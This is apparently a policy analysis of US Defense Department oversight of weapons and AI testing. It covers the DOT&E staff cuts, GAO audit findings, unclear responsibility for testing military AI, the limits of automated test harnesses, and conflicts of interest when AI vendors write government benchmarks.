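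Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cuts "reckless and damaging". The committee's Republican chairman, Roger Wicker, was more cautious but said the order would in effect reverse congressional policy. The defence act for fiscal 2026 later required the secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to do its job. In an August 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), members of both armed services committees said the department was not meeting that requirement and asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts. They also objected that the department had taken all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports off its website by the end of July.

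### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Weapon Systems Testing*, published on June 30, 2026, found that the cuts had reduced DOT&E's capacity to oversee testing. Action officers, the staff who assess individual weapons, had to cover more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to IDA's central test data for about two months and had trouble finding secure rooms for classified work.

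The number of programmes on DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The staff cuts don't explain the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing and the department had cancelled or merged others. Even so, the workload rose from between 2.1 and 3.2 programmes per civilian before the order, depending on which staff count is right, to 5.8 when the office had 30 posts. By January 2026 it had recovered to 45 posts, which still left 3.8 programmes for each. These figures exclude the lost contractors.

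The recovery was uneven. The cyber assessment programme had 10 posts before the order and nine in January 2026, while land warfare went from 19 to five. According to Military Times (2026), the reorganisation also eliminated the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. Losing that directorate probably matters more for AI than the overall staffing numbers, because AI testing needs new policy and methods as well as people to review individual programmes.

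The middle tier of acquisition, a route for fielding new equipment quickly, is another gap. DOT&E's list included only 15 of its roughly 110 programmes, and action officers worried that the services could use this route to avoid operational tests.

GAO's evidence on workload is stronger than its evidence on harm. Action officers warned that troops could receive weapons with undocumented faults, but these officers have an interest in a larger office, and GAO did not identify a case in which this had happened. However, an office that has stopped watching a programme is less likely to discover the programme's faults. In June 2026 DOT&E was still analysing its workforce and workload. It has a permanent director again, Amy Henninger.

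### AI in DOT&E's annual report

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) treats AI mainly as one of several technologies that testers have to catch up with, along with hypersonic and directed-energy weapons. It asks for more staff with AI skills and for better measurement of operators' workload and frustration as the military uses more AI. It also records that DOT&E completed a report for the Senate Armed Services Committee on testing whether AI systems can survive attack. But its summary of results doesn't separate AI-enabled systems from other weapons, so readers can't tell which perform better.

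The results for all weapons still show why independent testing is useful. DOT&E judged only four of 11 systems (36%) fully effective in operation, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. These results show that systems often reach operational testing with serious problems, though the sample is too small to conclude that weapons are getting worse.

In 10 of its 28 system evaluations, DOT&E couldn't fully assess the system because early fielding and early tests had produced too little data. This is likely to become more common for AI if the department holds to its target of deploying new models within 30 days.

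### Bringing testers in early

An independent tester who joins a programme at the end can report faults but do little to prevent them. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) compared the DoD's testing policies with the practices of leading companies, which involve testers early, test in repeated cycles, use detailed computer models of the product (digital twins), and collect users' feedback throughout.

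The DoD's policies for buying software and meeting urgent needs included some of these practices, but its policies for major weapons and the middle tier mostly didn't. The practices are therefore more likely to apply to an office chatbot than to a vehicle detector inside a new aircraft. GAO also looked at eight weapons programmes, and officials from nearly half said they hadn't asked testers for advice on the acquisition strategy. Involving testers late can cause long delays. Air Force testers said it had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation to get data and models from a contractor.

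GAO made 13 recommendations. The DoD agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to the August letter from members of Congress, the DoD had not yet addressed any of them.

The Defense Science Board (2024), a committee of outside advisers to the DoD, had reached a similar conclusion in August 2024. In five findings and recommendations, it called for continuous testing that isn't tied to the stages of a purchase. According to GAO, its detailed proposals included counting useful tests done before a programme formally begins, designing new systems to be easy to test, automating more tests, and training testers in new technology.

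The response was modest. The Pentagon's research and engineering office planned to include relevant proposals in a revised policy on developmental testing. A DOT&E official told GAO that the test community already knew about the problems and that DOT&E was acting on the recommendations through its existing strategy. Hegseth ordered the cuts nine months after the board's report.

### Who is responsible for AI testing

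The National Academies committee proposed in 2023 that the Air Force appoint a general or senior civilian as its champion for AI testing. This person would know both AI and testing, and would have the authority and money to make sure programmes planned for AI tests from the start. Without such a champion, a tester from one programme can't easily persuade another to pay for shared data or tools. It isn't clear whether the Air Force created the post.

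Responsibility is also unclear across the whole department. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, support removing many old barriers to military AI, but they criticise the June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI and national security for making assurance one of its four pillars without naming an office to run it or funding it. They add that the Pentagon cleared more AI vendors for its most secret networks without a matching increase in evaluation staff.

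CDAO is the obvious candidate to run the tests, but it both issues AI testing guidance and has to get new models into use within 30 days, and these jobs can conflict. CDAO used to report directly to the deputy defense secretary. It now belongs to the research and engineering office, a move that one of CDAO's leaders says has helped it work faster, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). The move doesn't necessarily make CDAO more independent, because the same chain of command promotes AI and oversees the testing guidance.

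CDAO is also short of staff. Oliverio (2026) reports that by February 2026 it had filled only three of 10 authorised posts for overseeing the responsible use of AI. The DoD had reported 378 uses of AI by then, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review that recommended action on the staff shortage. GAO (2023) found that the department couldn't fully identify which of its staff worked on AI or which jobs required AI skills. Without that information, the department can't easily tell how many AI testers it lacks.

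### Whether a harness can replace testers

The case for replacing some staff with a shared harness is strongest for repeated tests. Suppose each of the DoD's 378 AI uses needed a 400-question test, and seven vendors each released four new models a year. If pasting the questions into GenAI.mil by hand took 40 hours per run, testing every model for every use would take about 235 staff-years each year. A harness could do nearly all of that work. These figures are illustrative, since many of the uses don't involve language models and some could share a test.

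If two experts each spent 15 minutes on every question, writing one test would take 200 hours and writing all 378 would take about 42 staff-years. Language models could draft many of the questions and cut this time considerably, but experts would still have to check them. The agency would also have to be careful about using a bidder's model to write or mark the tests.

People also have to decide whether a test was adequate. DOT&E judged 10 of 26 tests in fiscal 2025 inadequate or only partly adequate. The reasons included test versions that differed from the fielded system, poor simulations, and ranges that couldn't reproduce realistic conditions. In each case, a harness could have produced a precise score without revealing the problem.

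A harness can therefore replace people who copy inputs, count errors and format reports, but it is a poor replacement for the action officer who notices that nobody tested the detector in fog. It could increase the need for such officers, because more tests produce more results to interpret. The members of Congress who wrote in August seem to expect some automation, as they asked how DOT&E would measure its success at duties that AI might supplement.

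A shared harness also needs an owner. DIU, which helps run MYSTIC DEPOT, could manage the software without any serious conflict of interest, but it would be safer for a service test agency or DOT&E to choose the held-back questions and approve the pass marks.

### Companies that sell AI and write its tests

Governments often turn to companies for tests because companies have the specialists. For example, Scale AI developed DualChem, a chemistry benchmark released in October 2026, under a research agreement with CAISI, which chose the subject. Its 600 questions cover chemistry that could serve both harmless and dangerous purposes. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested about 30 models, which generally got about half of the questions right, while the best got about 67%, according to FedScoop.

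Scale has several interests in this market. It sells testing services to governments and companies, and told FedScoop that it could build similar benchmarks in any field the government wanted. In 2025, DIU chose Scale to lead Thunderforge, a project that uses AI agents for military planning. Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought a large stake in Scale the same year.

None of this shows that DualChem is biased, and it gives the government a difficult test that it might have struggled to write alone. Scale says that the questions are held back from developers, and that the government should analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

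The conflict would be more serious if an agency used a company's test to choose between that company's partner and a rival. Suppose the company writes 1,000 questions and each model gets 500 right, including 100 that the other gets wrong. If the company drops 40 of the questions that only the rival got right, its partner scores 52.1% on the remaining 960 and the rival 47.9%. Every remaining question could be fair and every answer in the key correct, so an expert who reviewed the final test would find nothing wrong.

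An agency can prevent this by taking the whole pool of questions and drawing the final set at random before anyone runs a model on it. American procurement rules have long restricted contractors from evaluating their own or a competitor's products without safeguards, but the rules were written for contracts, and how they apply to a research agreement is less clear. An agency can itself bar any company that writes the test from bidding in that competition or supplying a bidder.

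This could discourage some of the most skilled companies from writing tests. If the agency can't find another author, it could ask its own experts or a research centre such as IDA to write a smaller second set of questions. If the two sets rank the bidders more differently than chance would explain, the agency should find out why before it awards the contract.
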